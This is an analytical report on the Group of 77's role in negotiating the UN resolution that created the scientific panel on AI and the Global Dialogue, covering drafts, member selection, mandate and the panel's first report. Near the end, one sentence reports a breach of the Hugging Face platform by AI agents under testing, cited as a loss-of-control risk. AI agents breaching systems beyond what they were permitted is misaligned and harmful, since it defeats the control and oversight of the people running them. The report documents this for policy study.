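# The Group of 77 and China in creating the UN scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

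## How the resolution was negotiated, January to August 2025

On 26 August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance (the Dialogue) by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the Assembly. The Panel's 40 experts serve in their personal capacity and publish a yearly assessment of research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments and other participants discuss how to govern AI. Neither body deals with military AI.

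Governments negotiated the resolution for eight months before adopting it without a vote. The Group of 77 and China (the Group), the largest bloc of developing countries at the UN, negotiated throughout as a single party. Much of the argument was about how much control governments, rather than scientists or companies, would have over the two bodies, and how poorer countries would benefit from them.

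### What governments had decided in 2024

The idea came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General. In September 2024 it recommended a scientific panel, comparable to those on climate change and atomic radiation, and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Governments took up both proposals the same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future.

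In the Compact, the Assembly decided to create the Panel and the Dialogue. It left for later their "terms of reference and modalities", meaning what each body would do and the rules for doing it. Member states began working these out in New York in January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). They had to settle who would choose the Panel's members, who would pay, and whether the Dialogue could reach agreements or only hold discussions.

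Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain ran the process as co-facilitators. The Assembly's President, Philemon Yang, had given them the task in November 2024, according to Envoy's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?*, a magazine article based on an interview with Gómez Hernández. They consulted governments, wrote the drafts, and looked for a version that none of them would block.

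### The Group and its negotiators

Mwaniki (2025) reports in *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* that developing countries founded the Group in 1964 to promote their shared economic interests and strengthen their position in UN negotiations, and that it now has 134 members. A bloc helps small diplomatic missions, which cannot follow every negotiation in New York and have little to bargain with on their own. In theory, a group of this size can outvote everyone else in the Assembly. That mattered less here because the co-facilitators wanted consensus, which means a single determined state outside the Group can also hold up a text.

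Negotiating as a bloc also takes time, because the members have to agree among themselves first. In mid-March, days before the first draft came out, the Group of 77 (2025) told the co-facilitators that its members were still discussing how to word their position on the Panel's secretariat.

Iraq chaired the Group in 2025 and read out its statements, but Kenya negotiated on its behalf. In its statement at the adoption, the Group of 77 (2025) thanked the Kenyan delegation for representing it throughout the eight months. Kenyan media credit Kenya with a larger role. Mwaniki names Tony Oweke, of Kenya's mission in New York, as the Group's lead negotiator, and quotes Kenya's ambassador, Ekitela Lokaale, saying that fellow ambassadors often had to step in to "unlock stalemates". Wanja, in *Kenya leads Global South to historic UN Consensus on AI Governance*, calls the Kenyan mission instrumental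 in brokering the final consensus. Nearly everyone quoted in these Kenyan reports is a Kenyan official, and the Group's statement confirms only that Kenya represented it, not how much of the final compromise was Kenya's doing.

### The calendar

The co-facilitators collected views until mid-March. From 19 March, governments worked on the wording in "readings", meetings where delegations go through a draft and propose edits.

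| Date (2025) | Step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | First consultation | Opening positions |
| 18 February | Consultation with stakeholders | Views of companies, researchers and civil society |
| 19 February | Second consultation with governments | More detailed proposals |
| 28 February | Elements paper | Summary of the ideas so far |
| 14 March | Third consultation with governments | Reactions to the elements paper |
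| 19 March | Zero draft | First negotiating text; five readings, 1 April to 12 May |
| 15 May | Rev 1 | Revised text; three readings, 20 to 28 May |
| 4 June | Rev 2 | Compromise proposals; one consultation, 11 June |
| 24 June | Rev 3 | Further revision after the Group withheld support |
| 17 July | Rev 4 | Intended final text |
| 1 August | Rev 5 | Replacement for Rev 4 |
| 26 August | Adoption | Decision by the General Assembly |

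The dates up to Rev 4 come from the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. The date of Rev 5 comes from the name of a file attached to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025). The President sent governments the final draft with this letter later in August.

Most of the Group's public statements came in the first phase. On 17 January the Group of 77 (2025) mostly raised general concerns, above all the digital divide between countries, though it already wanted a "strong intergovernmental foundation" for the Dialogue. By 19 February the Group of 77 (2025) had a detailed design for both bodies and promised to send more specific proposals in writing. Nine days later the co-facilitators compiled what they had heard in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), warning that its points were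 not necessarily language for the draft. At a meeting on 14 March, the Group praised the paper as a good foundation but rejected several things in it. It treated the meeting as its last chance to influence the zero draft.

In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, Rahimi-Midani (2025) complains that civil society, academia and industry got only two invitations in eight months, for a couple of hours each time, and says the rest of the process was for governments only. The UN's calendar is consistent with the two invitations, listing one stakeholder consultation in February and one information session on 2 April. Organisations could also send written submissions during February. Envoy describes a more open process, with online meetings that anyone interested could join, including Google and Microsoft. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully.

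This limits what outsiders can conclude about the Group's influence. The drafts and the Group's early statements are public, but the bargaining that connects them is not. If a later draft includes something the Group asked for, that does not prove the request caused the change. Another government may have wanted the same thing, or the co-facilitators may have meant to include it all along. For example, the Group pressed for geographical balance on the Panel from February, but the United Kingdom also strongly supported it. The Group's defeats are easier to identify. If it rejected an arrangement in March and the Assembly adopted it in August, the Group lost that point, however the bargaining went.

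### Two drafts that did not go through

When co-facilitators Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out Rev 2 on 4 June, they told delegations that the talks were entering their final stage. They planned one more consultation, on 11 June, and "shortly thereafter" a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline.

By 17 June the Group had stated that it was not in a position to support the draft, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The paper reports that the Group wanted institutional arrangements that gave priority to helping developing countries shape their own AI policies, laws and regulations, and that it insisted on the primacy of member states. Global Partners Digital, a civil society organisation, was campaigning for a larger role for stakeholders, so it was not neutral on the primacy of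 member states. It is also the only public source for the Group's refusal.

Global Partners Digital also disliked Rev 2, but it thought the new text had become too state-centred, which was nearly the opposite of the Group's objection. The draft had apparently moved towards the Group's position on the role of governments, but the Group still rejected it. Either the move fell well short of what the Group wanted, or the draft's lack of support for developing countries mattered more. The silence procedure did not follow soon after. The co-facilitators issued Rev 3 on 24 June, and the next text came more than three weeks later.

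On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) tried again, circulating Rev 4 as the "final draft" and putting it under silence until 1 p.m. New York time the next day. That left a bloc of 134 countries very little time to consult its capitals. The text did not go through, and a Rev 5 followed two weeks later. Presumably at least one state broke the silence or signalled that it would. There is no public record of who objected or why.

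Rev 4, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), provided for governments to negotiate a declaration on AI governance. The adopted text provides only for consultations on "common understandings", which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) singles out as the most significant change from Rev 4. CADE adds that an earlier plan, in Rev 3, for a full Assembly resolution on AI governance had already proved contentious. Replacing the declaration with consultations took the text further from the clear outcome that the Group wanted, but another edit favoured the Group by adding "due consideration to nominations from Member States" to the rules for choosing the Panel. Changes in both directions suggest a trade, or more than one dissatisfied party, but they do not show who objected.

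### The adoption and the statements

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August without a vote. Kenyan reports overstate this as the unanimous agreement of all 193 member states. Adoption without a vote means that no state insisted on one, and the speeches that followed contained a fair number of reservations. The fullest source for the speeches is the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting that is garbled in places. The UN's press summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, covers the speeches of the Group and the European Union on AI but omits the American one.

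Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution, as it had from the Pact for the Future. A state that dissociates lets a text pass but puts on record that it does not share in the agreement. The United States dissociated itself only from the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. Its representative said that the country rejected "efforts by global bodies to assert undue influence over AI governance", and described the Panel as a non-binding scientific process. The United States saw no need for governments in the Dialogue to agree on areas of common understanding, and thought that trying to do so would hinder frank discussion. It therefore objected even to the weakened clause that had replaced the declaration, though not strongly enough to call a vote. By February 2026 its position had hardened. It voted against the appointment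 of the Panel's members and called both bodies a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

The European Union found the process "tougher than expected" and was "not entirely satisfied" with the result, but joined the consensus. Its main concerns had been the Panel's scientific independence and keeping the Dialogue open to stakeholders. The United Kingdom stressed that the limit of two Panel members per nationality did not entitle any country to a seat, and regretted that the cost of the two bodies was still unknown. Russia stressed that both bodies were limited to non-military AI and wanted the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to play the key role in technical standards. China backed the Group's statement and also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization,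 which it had proposed the month before.

### What the Group said it wanted

Iraq, speaking for the Group, called the outcome "balanced and forward-looking" and joined the consensus. It also warned that the Group's flexibility during the talks should not be mistaken for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities. "First and foremost" was capacity-building, or helping countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The Group also wanted meaningful participation in nominations to the Panel, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and for both mechanisms to continue under a strong intergovernmental framework. The last point still matters because the Assembly may reconsider the mechanisms' terms at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

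These four priorities are an obvious but lenient standard for judging the result. The Group worded them on the day of the adoption, when it already knew the text, and they are broad enough that a modest clause could count as success. Its demands in the spring had been far more specific and included a plenary of government representatives above the scientists.

Iran kept closer to those demands. It aligned itself with the Group's statement but said that the key priorities in a letter from the Group had been "largely disregarded". These were a plenary through which governments would engage with the Panel, a central role for member states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for developing countries. Iran did not date the letter, so it is unclear whether it is connected with the refusal in June. Iran also had a stake in the outcome, since it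 wanted the choice of the Panel's members "firmly under the authority of member states". Still, its list is specific enough to check against the resolution item by item, unlike the Group's broader wording.

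## Who chooses the Panel's members, and from which regions

In February 2025 the Group of 77 proposed that governments be part of the Panel, under a structure like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments and scientists assess climate research. Government representatives would form a plenary, states would elect a smaller bureau to guide the work, and independent scientists would carry out the assessments in working groups. The Group also asked for equitable representation of developing countries at every level. In March it proposed largely the same structure again.

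### The climate panel as a model

The IPCC has 195 member governments. Their representatives meet at least once a year and decide by consensus on the budget, work programme and outline of each report. They also elect a bureau of 34 scientists. IPCC (2023) requires the bureau to reflect "balanced geographical representation with due consideration for scientific and technical requirements".

Governments and accredited observer organisations nominate experts to write IPCC reports, and the IPCC's bureau selects authors from the nominees, weighing expertise, range of views, region and gender. Hundreds of unpaid authors then write two drafts for outside review, and governments comment on the second. Governments also make the final decisions, approving the Summary for Policymakers at working group sessions before the full plenary considers the report.

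The Group borrowed the plenary, the elected bureau, an executive committee and the nomination process for authors from the IPCC. It did not say in either statement whether the Panel's plenary would also approve reports. That power is probably the most important, since a government that can object to a sentence has far more influence over the findings than one that can only elect officers. Critics could reasonably assume that a body "akin to the IPCC" would have this power.

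The co-facilitators' elements paper of February instead suggested open nominations "overseen by a selection committee", without specifying who would sit on it. In March the Group of 77 "strongly" rejected the committee as unnecessary, because states would elect the bureau and clear criteria would govern the choice of scientists. Presumably the Group also objected because a committee would take the choice away from states. With 134 members, it could expect to do well in any election among governments.

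The Group mainly argued that the Panel had to balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility", which required separate tiers with clearly defined roles. It did not explain why, but there are several plausible reasons. Governments are more likely to act on findings from a body in which they have a say. If they have their own tier, they also have less reason to fight over which scientists are appointed. And a plenary has room for every member state, whereas a panel of 40 experts leaves at least 153 of the UN's 193 members without a national on it.

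The Group also worried about dependence on companies, according to Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who now co-chairs the Panel. She briefed the Assembly in June 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, she credited Tony Oweke, the Group's negotiator, with identifying the central question as whether science can stay independent of both politics and the industry that builds AI. She said independence had been contentious because developing countries know what it means to depend on systems that they did not build and cannot inspect.

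### Objections from civil society and industry

ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a letter of 4 April 2025 signed by seven civil society organisations and three researchers, argued against government control. It responded to the zero draft, which gave governments less control than the Group's design did. The draft had no plenary of governments, only a 40-member Advisory Committee, elected by the Assembly, whose members would serve in their personal capacity. The signatories still found this too "government-centric". Because the draft did not explain how the Advisory Committee would relate to the experts in charge of the reports, the signatories feared that the committee could "mediate or neutralise" the findings. They also doubted that good scientists would work unpaid for a panel that was not fully independent, and warned that the draft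 as a whole could help to legitimise repressive uses of digital technology.

These objections apply more strongly to what the Group wanted. Governments buy AI systems and use them for policing and surveillance, so a government plenary would give some users of these systems authority over the scientists assessing them. If the plenary also approved reports by consensus, as in the IPCC, any one government could hold up an unwelcome finding. The signatories accepted that the Panel needed political support, which they thought should come through a human rights framework, but they did not propose another way of choosing its members.

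Companies shared the worry about governments but also wanted seats on the Panel. CCIA, an association of computer, internet and telecommunications firms, called it essential to include industry representatives and asked for safeguards against "undue political interference" in the Panel's output. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) argued that many AI breakthroughs come from the private sector, where much of the expertise lies, and that company scientists would keep the Panel's discussions close to real developments.

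This is a serious argument, because people outside the leading companies often cannot see what the newest systems do. But the same scientists may have a financial stake in what the Panel concludes. The civil society letter asked for protection against "corporate capture" as well as state dominance, so the critics of government control disagreed about who should have influence instead.

### An attempt at a compromise

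Later in April, three academics at Oxford and the University of California tried to combine government involvement with scientific independence. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed that the Assembly elect a council of 40 states for three-year terms. Each region would get three or four seats and the rest would be open, with an informal norm that the leading AI countries should always be included. The Secretary-General would propose a slate of 15 to 20 experts for the council to approve. People with current ties to government or industry could not serve on this expert committee, though each of four working groups could include up to three experts from industry. Companies would otherwise advise through a council of their own.

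The most original part is the voting rule. The experts would write the annual report, and their text would stand unless a two-thirds majority of the council, or 27 of the 40 states, voted to change it. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent. In the IPCC, one government can block consensus, and Morse and colleagues thought that a panel reporting every year on a fast-moving technology could not work that way. They pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization as technical bodies where smaller councils of states already oversee experts.

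The proposal would protect scientists from a single hostile government but not from a large bloc. If the Group held the same share of the council as of the UN, it would have about 28 seats, just enough to rewrite a report on its own. The seats for each region and for leading AI countries would probably keep it below that number. Without consensus, the council would also need a two-thirds vote to approve a report, so 14 states could block approval. No draft of the resolution included such a council.

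### From two committees to a single list

The co-facilitators changed the selection rule in every draft.

| Text (2025) | Who chooses | Geography and nationality | Nominations by states | Updates to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20-member Expert Committee; Assembly elects 40-member Advisory Committee | Equal split of the 40 Advisory seats among regional groups | Invited for the Expert Committee, alongside others | None specified |
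| Rev 1, 15 May | Appointment committee of 20 picks 40 members | Panel's officers drawn from the regional groups | For half of the appointment committee | Twice a year, to a Plenary on AI |
| Rev 2, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends a closed list of 40; Assembly appoints | "Geographic and gender balance" | "Due consideration", along with other nominations | Once a year, to the Assembly |
| Rev 3, 24 June | Secretary-General recommends; Assembly appoints | Adds "balanced geographic representation" and a cap of two per nationality | As in Rev 2 | Up to twice a year |
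| Rev 4, 17 July | As in Rev 3 | Cap of two per affiliation replaces the nationality cap; adds varying levels of technological development | No mention | Up to twice a year |
| Final text, 26 August | As in Rev 3 | Both caps; keeps the other wording of Rev 4 | "Due consideration" | Up to twice a year |

The zero draft had the strictest geographical rule. The Assembly would have divided the Advisory Committee's seats equally among the five regional groups of states that the UN uses to distribute elected posts, giving each group eight. The Group of 77 would have gained elections and a regional quota for this committee, but not for the Expert Committee, whose scientists would have run the Panel. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) explains that the Expert Committee would have defined the research areas and overseen all the reports, while the Advisory Committee would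 only have contributed to them.

Rev 1 came closest to what the Group had asked for. It introduced a Plenary on AI, a subsidiary body of the Assembly that would meet twice a year, discuss the Panel's work and provide input, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The Plenary would also elect ten members of an Independent Appointment Committee from states' nominees. The Secretary-General would appoint the other ten, and the committee would then choose the Panel. The Group had rejected a selection committee in March, but states would have chosen half the members of this one.

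CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists among the main changes in Rev 2, three weeks later, the removal of both bodies and of the rule tying the Panel's officers to regional groups. Instead, the Secretary-General would recommend a "closed list" of 40 names to the Assembly. Governments would formally gain more power, because the Assembly would appoint every member, but in practice they could do little more than accept or reject the list. This ambiguity may help explain how Global Partners Digital could find Rev 2 too state-centred while the Group refused to support it.

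Rev 3 of the UN General Assembly text restored some firmer language on geography. The new phrase, "balanced geographic representation", nearly matches the IPCC's rule for its bureau but sets no number of seats. The cap of two members per nationality was more concrete, and stopped the United States or China from filling the Panel with their many qualified researchers.

The UN General Assembly draft of 17 July, Rev 4, removed this cap on members from one country and the reference to states' nominations. Under that draft, a country could have supplied any number of members, subject to the general requirement of balance and a limit of two members working for the same institution. The final text restored both provisions. It also dropped the words "and other nominations", so governments' candidates are now the only ones it singles out for "due consideration". This is only a small gain for the Group,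 because the Secretary-General can consider a nomination and then ignore it.

The rule on conflicts of interest also changed between drafts. The zero draft required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. Rev 2 extended disclosure to members' time on the Panel, as the civil society letter had requested, but only "encourages" it. Rev 3 made disclosure compulsory again, and the final text keeps this version. Candidates must declare their interests, but are not disqualified for having them.

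### The appointment and the vote

Candidates applied individually, with or without a government's backing. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) asked for a form and a short CV in English, and offered no pay. The English requirement and lack of pay probably favoured people with secure jobs at internationally connected institutions. More than 2,600 people applied from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital technology office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, according to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres announced the 40 recommended names on 4 February 2026.

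The Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February, for terms until February 2029. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the list passed by 117 to 2, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The United States mostly objected to the UN having such a panel at all. According to Newsday (2026), the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that her country would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also criticised the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members. That complaint has some substance, because although the UN published its criteria, its FAQ gives no shortlist and does not identify the candidates whom governments nominated.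 Two Americans are on the Panel, so the United States was not protesting against its own exclusion.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom it described as Russia's nominee. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned Russian bank, and Ukraine saw a potential conflict of interest. The Panel's rule requires members only to disclose such conflicts, so a conflict does not by itself disqualify them. The case suggests that at least one government's nomination led to a seat.

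Uruguay, which had taken over as chair of the Group of 77, endorsed the list. The Group recognised the Secretary-General's efforts to ensure "broad geographical representation" and regretted that anyone had called a vote. It did not mention a plenary or an elected bureau.

Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the Group but did not vote in favour. China did. Argentina, which had dissociated itself from the resolution in August, neither opposed the list nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. No full record of the vote seems to be publicly available, and 72 states cast no vote. Still, only about 60 UN members are outside the Group, so at least half of the votes in favour must have come from inside it.

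### Who got the seats

The table counts the Panel's members by regional group, based on the nationalities given on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. It compares that count with an equal split between the groups, as in the zero draft's Advisory Committee, and with a split in proportion to the number of countries in each group. The United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States* page lists Israel, Türkiye and the United States as Western for electoral purposes.

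| Regional group | Panel members | Equal split | UN members | Proportional share of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 8 | 8 | 54 | 11.2 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 8 | 54 | 11.2 |
| Eastern European | 3 | 8 | 23 | 4.8 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | 8 | 33 | 6.8 |
| Western European and other | 15 | 8 | 29 | 6.0 |

An equal split would give each regional group eight seats. The Western group has 15, two and a half times its proportional share. Africa has eight, Latin America and the Caribbean has four, and Eastern Europe has fewer than four. Together, the African, Asia-Pacific and Latin American groups hold 22 seats, compared with 24 under an equal split and about 29 under a proportional one.

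Regional groups are only a rough guide to the Group's representation on the Panel, because Japan, South Korea and Mexico are not members of the Group. Counting China, 19 of the 40 experts, just under half, are nationals of the Group's countries, whereas those countries make up more than two thirds of the UN's member states.

Whether this is "balanced" depends on the benchmark. AI researchers are concentrated in rich countries, so selecting on expertise alone would probably have produced a more lopsided panel. The nationality cap also seems to have had an effect, since China, Germany and the United States each have the maximum of two members. But the Group had asked for equitable representation, and Western countries have more seats than either formula would give them. The only other regional group with a surplus is Asia-Pacific, which has a small one under the equal split.

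Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. Of the eight Africans, four hold university posts in Europe or North America: Tegawendé Bissyandé in Luxembourg, Adji Bousso Dieng at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady in Zurich and Rita Orji in Canada. The members from Iran and from Saint Kitts and Nevis teach in the United States. These researchers may know their home countries' problems well, and Bissyandé also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. But the Group wanted the Panel to reflect conditions in developing countries, and nationality is weak evidence of that. Vukosi Marivate, who works in Pretoria, and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who works in Kampala, fit that aim more clearly.

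The Panel has no quota for industry, but its members include researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The Oxford proposal would have excluded all of them from its expert committee. The Microsoft employee, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, is an Ethiopian who runs a laboratory in Kenya, so he counts as one of Africa's eight members.

### What remained of the plenary

The Panel's updates to the General Assembly are all that remains of the Group's proposal for a government plenary. The co-chairs must hear governments' views in an "interactive dialogue" up to twice a year. Governments can question the co-chairs but do not vote, and according to the UN's FAQ, the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

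At the first update, on 19 June 2026, Uruguay asked on the Group's behalf how the Panel would include regional perspectives while remaining impartial and avoiding conflicts of interest. The European Union asked how the Panel managed such conflicts when many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa cited continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents. The other co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said no single member could veto the majority view. Members who disagreed could have their dissent recorded at the end of the report, but none had done so.

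India aligned itself with the Group's statement and then urged the Panel to avoid "becoming a forum for political negotiation". That is hard to reconcile with a plenary of governments like the IPCC's. India may never have been keen on such a plenary, or the Group's members may have stopped pursuing the idea once the resolution settled the matter.

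## What the Panel may do, and who pays for it

The Group of 77 also wanted the Panel to do more than the Assembly eventually allowed. In February 2025 it proposed assessments of AI's "risks, opportunities, and governance". It suggested five topics under opportunities, including AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, but only one under risks. Under governance, the Panel would look for gaps in the rules and for areas where countries could cooperate. The Panel would summarise existing research but could also commission studies where knowledge was missing, particularly for developing countries. In March the Group also asked for fellowships or training programmes, citing the IPCC's scholarships as a precedent.

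The table sets these requests beside the resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in August.

| Item | The Group's request | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and governance | Opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military domain |
| Research | Synthesis, plus power to commission studies | Synthesis and analysis of existing research |
| Publications | Annual reports, quarterly digests, special reports | One annual summary report, with optional thematic briefs |
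| Training | Fellowships or training programmes | None |
| Staff | Possibly a dedicated UN office | Secretariat support "within existing resources" |
| Funding | Arrangements transparent to all states | Voluntary contributions, made public |

### A panel that summarises

The co-facilitators had settled most of the mandate by 4 June. Rev 2 of the UN General Assembly text already provided for "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" and optional briefs. Later drafts added only that the assessments should be "evidence-based". "Non-prescriptive" means the Panel can describe the likely effects of different policies but cannot tell governments which to adopt.

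The Group came closer to getting original research at the start, when the United Nations elements paper of 28 February included "targeted research on capacity-building gaps" among the Panel's tasks, along with early warnings about fast-moving technologies. Rev 2 omits both. The Group probably never had much chance of getting the word "governance" included, because governments, including its own members, had already agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact on a panel with a narrower mandate to assess impacts, risks and opportunities.

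In principle, a panel that studies AI's impacts can report how AI affects employment, but it would also need to study governance to report whether a government's AI law works. The Panel has not treated the absence of the word "governance" as a prohibition. One of its seven working groups covers governance, and Ressa told the Assembly in June 2026 that members had discussed a brief on how well governance instruments work, according to the United Nations transcript.

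The limit to non-military AI became stricter as the talks went on. Rev 2 of the UN General Assembly text mentioned it only when recalling the Compact. Rev 3 applied it to the resolution itself, and the final version also applies it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The Group's statements of February and March do not mention military AI. The limit excludes certain users of AI more than certain technologies. When Russia raised it at the same meeting, Bengio replied that the Panel had left military applications out of its report, and added that AI able to find flaws in software raises security problems beyond the military, since criminals and terrorists can use it too.

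### Arguments for a narrow mandate

One reason for the Panel to stick to summaries is that new studies would slow it down and cost money. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes three, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by Tony Oweke, the Group's former negotiator. At that pace, a panel on AI would describe systems that few people still used. But Oweke also points out that long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, and that the Panel's thematic briefs receive less scrutiny than its annual reports.

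The Group also wanted frequent publications, and its quarterly digests would have come out more often than anything in the resolution. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed something similar, with a report from each working group, an update six months later and special reports in between. The main obstacle is labour, because the Panel's members are unpaid and Ressa said they had spent much more time on the work than they expected. Quarterly digests would probably have needed the dedicated office that the Group also had in mind.

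Bengio defended the narrow mandate as a way to protect the Panel's independence. He told the Assembly that if the Panel made recommendations, it would quickly become politicised and find it hard to stick to the evidence. This is a good argument against recommendations but a weak one against commissioning research, because the scientists could have chosen the studies themselves.

The argument about duplication is weaker still, because studies of neglected countries would have overlapped less with existing work than summaries of research do. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, already summarises research on AI's capabilities and risks, and Ressa said the Panel had relied on it. The United Nations' FAQ nevertheless presents the Panel as filling a gap that no existing body addresses.

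The Group argued for such studies because existing research leaves gaps, which the Panel has since confirmed. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies lean towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work. Even a fair summary of this literature will contain little about informal workers in Lagos. The Panel can point out this gap, but it has no way to fill it under its mandate.

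### The dispute over recommendations

At the Assembly's June meeting with the co-chairs, Uruguay, speaking for the Group, asked whether the first report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". It also asked how to give developing countries access to technology and infrastructure, how to finance this, and how to deal with intellectual property barriers. China and the Philippines also wanted recommendations. India again differed from the Group, warning the Panel against "policy prescription" and asking it to give AI's opportunities as much attention as its risks.

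Bengio answered that the Panel does not make recommendations, and Ressa told governments that policy was their job. Neither addressed the questions on financing, technology transfer or intellectual property during the meeting, although governments could also send questions in writing. Algeria asked where developing countries with limited resources should concentrate their efforts and got no direct reply either.

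The Group was asking for something ruled out by the resolution it had helped to negotiate. But the request reflects a real difficulty, because governments with their own AI specialists can turn a neutral summary into policy, while others may not know what to do with it. The European Union and the United Kingdom accepted that the Panel would not prescribe policy, but evidently expected that limit to be difficult to observe. They asked how the Panel would make clear that a finding called for action without overstepping its mandate.

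### The first report

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. By then, its members had met online more than 60 times and spent three days together in Madrid. According to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* web page, the central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's growing capabilities, and the next annual report is due for the second Dialogue in May 2027.

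Four of the report's eight main findings nonetheless deal largely with developing countries' concerns: the concentration of AI, its uneven benefits and what countries need to use it. The Panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, leaving 10% for all others. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are absent from major discussions on AI governance. It argues that the "AI divide" concerns the capacity to influence how AI develops as well as access to it, which is close to the Group's own view.

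Some of the examples are more useful than these totals. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat patients. The Indian case supports the Group's view that access to a tool achieves little without skills and institutions to support it.

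The Panel mostly presents solutions as options, such as computing credits for local developers, joint doctoral programmes and regional AI safety institutes. But in a passage on chatbots, it writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, which most governments would consider at least partly prescriptive.

Limited translation is a more obvious weakness. The Panel's website offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. The elements paper had envisaged every publication in all six, but the resolution did not include this. Delegations working in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish therefore have only the summary in their own language, even though the Panel devotes several pages to how badly AI serves most of the world's languages.

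The first thematic brief followed on 21 September and examined a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In June, Ressa had listed the environment, child safety and financial markets among the possible topics for later briefs, but not the AI divide. The Panel chooses its own topics, so the Group can suggest one but cannot require it.

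### From "capacity gaps" to paragraph 9

Capacity-building was the Group's first priority, but Rev 2 mentioned it only as "capacity gaps" in a list of topics for the Dialogue. After the Group refused to support that draft, Rev 3 included a much longer clause on the topic and a new paragraph about the UN's agencies. The timing makes this probably the clearest sign of the Group's influence on the text, though it isn't proof.

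The longer clause stayed in the text unchanged, as paragraph 4(b). It covers access to AI applications, related skills and high-performance computing, the powerful machines that large AI models need. However, paragraph 4 lists subjects for discussion and does not commit anyone to provide computers or train engineers. It also refers to "existing" mechanisms, so it creates no new programme.

Paragraph 9 became weaker after Rev 3. In that draft, the Assembly "decides" that the work of the Panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute", together with UN agencies, to cooperation on capacity-building. In the final text, the Assembly "stresses" that this work will help inform and improve such efforts, and "encourages" the agencies to take the work into consideration.

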